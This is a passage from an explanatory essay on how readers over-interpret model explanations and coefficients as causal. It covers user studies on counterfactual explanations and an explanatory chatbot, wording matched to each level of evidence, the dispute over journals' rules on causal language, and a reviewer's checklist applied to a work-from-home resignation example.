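The prediction alone did not detectably change recommendations (p = 0.74 against the control group), but the counterfactual explanations increased them (p < 0.001 against either of the other groups). The explanations did not significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary (p = 0.36), so the increase cannot easily be explained by people thinking the features were better predictors. Recommendations for a degree and for a change of sector were high in every group, and the groups differed clearly only on the other seven features, such as the office plant.

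A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and warned half of them that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes. Among those who saw counterfactual explanations, the warning lowered the recommendations (p = 0.01). Tešić and Hahn plot the ratings but do not state the size of the drop. Comparisons in their appendix suggest that the warning worked only in part. It lowered the recommendations to about the level given by people who had seen only the prediction, but this was still higher than in a control group that had read a similar warning (p = 0.002). In this larger experiment the prediction alone also raised the recommendations (p < 0.001), so the 0.74 from the first experiment is poor evidence that a bare prediction is harmless.

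Tešić and Hahn invented the AI system's explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) used real readable models, a logistic regression and a decision tree that predicted the risk of disease. Each of their 200 participants saw four accurate explanations of one model. Each explanation came with one statement that people could judge from it and one that they could not, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, a chart of feature importance shows how much the model relies on body mass index, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

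| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognized what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the predictions for two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the coefficients of their regression. Random guessing among "true", "false" and "cannot infer" would be right a third of the time, and people did worse than that for three of the four explanations. They most often read too much into the two explanations they understood best.

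People understood the explanations of the logistic regression and the tree about equally well, but the odds of recognizing what an explanation left out were about 1.4 times as high for the regression. The tree used only three features, compared with the regression's seven, and Xuan and colleagues suggest that people over-read a model more when it looks easy. Many assumed that the feature in the tree's first question was the most important, which isn't necessarily true. For both the importance chart and the model itself, people who over-read were also significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

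Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people to find out how such mistakes arise. The participants looked at explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, they usually made up a rule for inferring it. All nine judged a feature's importance from the steepness or shape of a curve showing how the score would change with that feature. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. Four decided which way to change a feature from the fact that it had lowered the score. Showing participants all the explanations side by side did not reliably help, because they tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought.

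The researchers then tested a chatbot on 316 people. One version told users why the explanation on the screen could not answer their question. The full version also gave them an explanation that could answer it. The table shows how often people later recognized, without the chatbot's help, that an explanation could not answer a question.

| What people had used beforehand | Contributions of each feature | Curves for one applicant |
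|---|---|---|
| The explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Only Tešić and Hahn tested beliefs about causes in the world. The other two studies tested beliefs about the model, and misjudging a feature's importance is a mistake whether or not the reader cares about causes. None of the three studies showed people a real readable model and then asked what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. People would probably read too much into the model in that case too, but this is an extrapolation from the three studies.

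The chatbot results do suggest how to write a better warning than "correlation is not causation", which doesn't answer readers' question. In a report on the software company's model, the writer could explain that staff give larger discounts to less interested customers, so the company can't tell from the model whether discounts help but could find out by running a trial.

### Wording for each level of evidence

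The software company's discounts illustrate the wording that each kind of evidence supports. In the earlier invented example, the model's coefficient on discounts was −3, but the true effect was +2.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | The model subtracts 3 points from the predicted chance of renewal for each extra unit of discount. |
| Records of a representative sample | Customers with larger discounts renewed less often last year. |
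| A regression with other features, and an interval that excludes zero | Larger discounts are associated with less renewal, given region and length of contract. |
| A causal graph, and data on every confounder in it | An extra unit of discount raises the chance of renewal by about 2 points, assuming that the customer's need for the product is the only confounder and that the survey measured it well. |
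| A randomized trial with 10,000 customers in each group | Offering an extra unit of discount raised renewal by 2 points (95% interval 0.9 to 3.1) among customers whose contracts were about to end. |

The direction changes between the third row and the fourth, so an author can't turn an association into a causal claim by choosing a stronger verb. The causal claim needs its own estimate, which may have the opposite sign.

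In a causal claim, the words after "given" and "assuming" matter as much as the verb. Readers can spot a mediator in a list of features and dispute a stated assumption, but they can do neither if the writer says only "after adjustment."

Words such as "may" and "could" are a poor substitute for explaining why a causal claim is uncertain. *Watch your language*, which examined 200 observational studies in veterinary medicine, found that authors commonly qualified causal words this way. "Discounts may reduce renewal" is still a causal claim, though a less confident one, and readers can't tell from it whether the doubt comes from a small sample or an unmeasured confounder.

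"Risk factor" can mean either a predictor or a cause. *Watch your language* classifies it as non-causal. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a 2025 review, found the term in 59 of 66 articles, and some authors of those articles used it to mean a known cause or a target for intervention. An author who means "predictor" or "cause" should use that word.

Even the first row of the table can require care. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, describe a method that builds a separate linear formula for each case, partly from similar cases that a neural network selects. They state that the coefficients are contributions to that formula's score and do not imply causality. They add that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still influence the prediction, because it may affect which cases the network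 selects. This description is unusually exact, but the warning about causality is in an appendix, while the abstract calls the coefficients "feature effects" and mentions finding "risk genes". Someone who reads only the abstract could easily mistake the coefficients for causal effects.

In 1899 the statistician Udny Yule used regression to study changes in pauperism in England, and he noted in a footnote that, strictly speaking, "due to" should be read as "associated with". This substitution is more useful as a test than as a disclaimer. If a recommendation no longer follows after the substitution is made throughout, it depended on the causal reading, and the author needs to defend that reading.

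### The dispute over causal language

Some medical journals try to prevent false causal claims by restricting causal language. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, JAMA allows it only for randomized trials, and the New England Journal of Medicine does not allow it in observational studies. There is a good case for such rules. People act on causal claims, and a false one may lead doctors to adopt a useless drug or a company to abandon discounts that work. Most regressions come without a causal graph or any discussion of unmeasured variables. Editors can also enforce a rule about words without judging whether an adjustment set is right.

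The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued against such euphemisms in a 2018 article, *The C-Word*. In his view, researchers who want to know about a causal effect should say so and define it as what a hypothetical trial would measure. One reason to agree is that adjusting for confounders makes little sense unless the goal is to estimate a causal effect. A forecaster can include any feature that improves the forecast and doesn't need to distinguish confounders from mediators. If a paper calls everything an association, readers can't tell which numbers the authors intended as estimates of effects, so they can't object that the authors adjusted for the wrong variables.

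Van Cauwenberg and colleagues write that researchers in their own field, nutrition and physical activity, avoid causal words when they state their aims but then end with policy recommendations that make sense only if the relationship is causal. They add that the Table 2 fallacy is very common in the field and that they have committed it themselves.

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022) examined 1,170 articles from 18 prominent journals. In 44.5 percent of them, the recommendations implied more causality than the sentences that reported the findings. "Associate" was the most common linking word in the abstracts, but more than half of the study's reviewers thought that "association" implied at least some causality.

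Vague wording may even make a study more persuasive. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (2023) compared readers' reactions to abstracts with plainly causal wording and abstracts with ambiguous statistical wording. Readers rated the design and analysis more highly when the wording was ambiguous, and they thought the evidence supported the policy recommendations at least as well. So researchers who use ambiguous wording can get credit for caution while readers still draw the causal conclusion.

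These findings weaken the case for banning the word "cause", because the ban doesn't seem to stop readers from interpreting claims as causal. But the findings don't support using the word more freely. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* strongly discourages researchers from simply replacing "predicts" with "causes", and recommends thinking about the causal question from the start.

Excessive caution can also do harm. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* argues that researchers have to weigh the harm from false claims against the harm from missed effects in each context. Missing a real effect may do more harm than a false claim if the treatment is cheap and safe, but less if it is expensive or dangerous. Readers can weigh these harms only if they know that the claim is causal and what it assumes. It is probably best to use causal words openly in the question and the assumptions,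 and to word each result as strongly as its evidence supports.

### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a company fits a linear model to predict which of its 8,000 employees will resign within a year. The features are pay, department, length of commute, job satisfaction and whether the employee works from home at least three days a week. Of the 2,000 employees who work from home that much, 18 percent resign, compared with 12 percent of the others. With the other features fixed, the model's predicted chance of resigning is 4 percentage points higher for those who work from home that much. The personnel department writes: "Working from home drives resignations. Bringing everyone back to the office would prevent 120 resignations a year."

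| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim rest on a correct description of the model? | Yes, the model adds 4 points for working from home. | Pass |
| Could the association be due to chance? | Probably not, since the 95% interval is about 2 to 6 points. | Pass |
| How did people get into the data? | The company included everyone it employed on 1 April. | Pass |
| Did the feature come before the outcome? | The company recorded home working in January and counted resignations from April. | Pass |
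| Are there comparable people with both options? | Office staff do both. Warehouse staff never work from home, but the claim is not about them. | Pass |
| Does the number in the claim come from the right comparison? | No, 120 is 6 percent of 2,000, which uses the raw gap. The model's 4 points would give 80. | Fail |
| What exactly would someone do? | "Bringing everyone back" could mean an order, a bonus or a better office. | Fail |
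| Could the feature have changed anything that the model holds fixed? | Yes, home working may affect job satisfaction, which the company measured in March. | Fail |
| Which common causes are missing? | Employees who were already looking for another job may have asked to work from home. | Fail |
| Has anyone looked for a result that would prove the claim wrong? | No. | Fail |

Job hunting, the missing common cause, could account for the whole association. The model's average predicted chance of resigning is 16.5 percent if everyone works from home and 12.5 percent if nobody does. The ratio is 1.32, which has an E-value of about 2. Job hunting would therefore be enough to explain the association if it were twice as common among home workers and doubled the chance of resigning, and it plausibly raises that chance by much more.

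The vague intervention is just as serious a problem. If most of the people in the data chose where to work, the model compares those who chose to work from home with those who chose to come in. An order to return could itself make people resign, and nobody in these records received one. Even with a perfect estimate of the effect of choosing to work from home, the company would not know how many people would leave after such an order.

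The personnel department could defend this version: "Employees who work from home at least three days a week are more likely to resign than colleagues with similar pay, department, commute and job satisfaction (by 4 points, 95% interval about 2 to 6). We don't know whether home working is the reason, because people who were already looking for another job may have asked for it." If the company still wanted to bring people back, it could first order a random selection of teams to return and compare their resignations with those of the other teams. The comparison would include any resignations the order provoked, which the company needs to count before extending the order to everyone.
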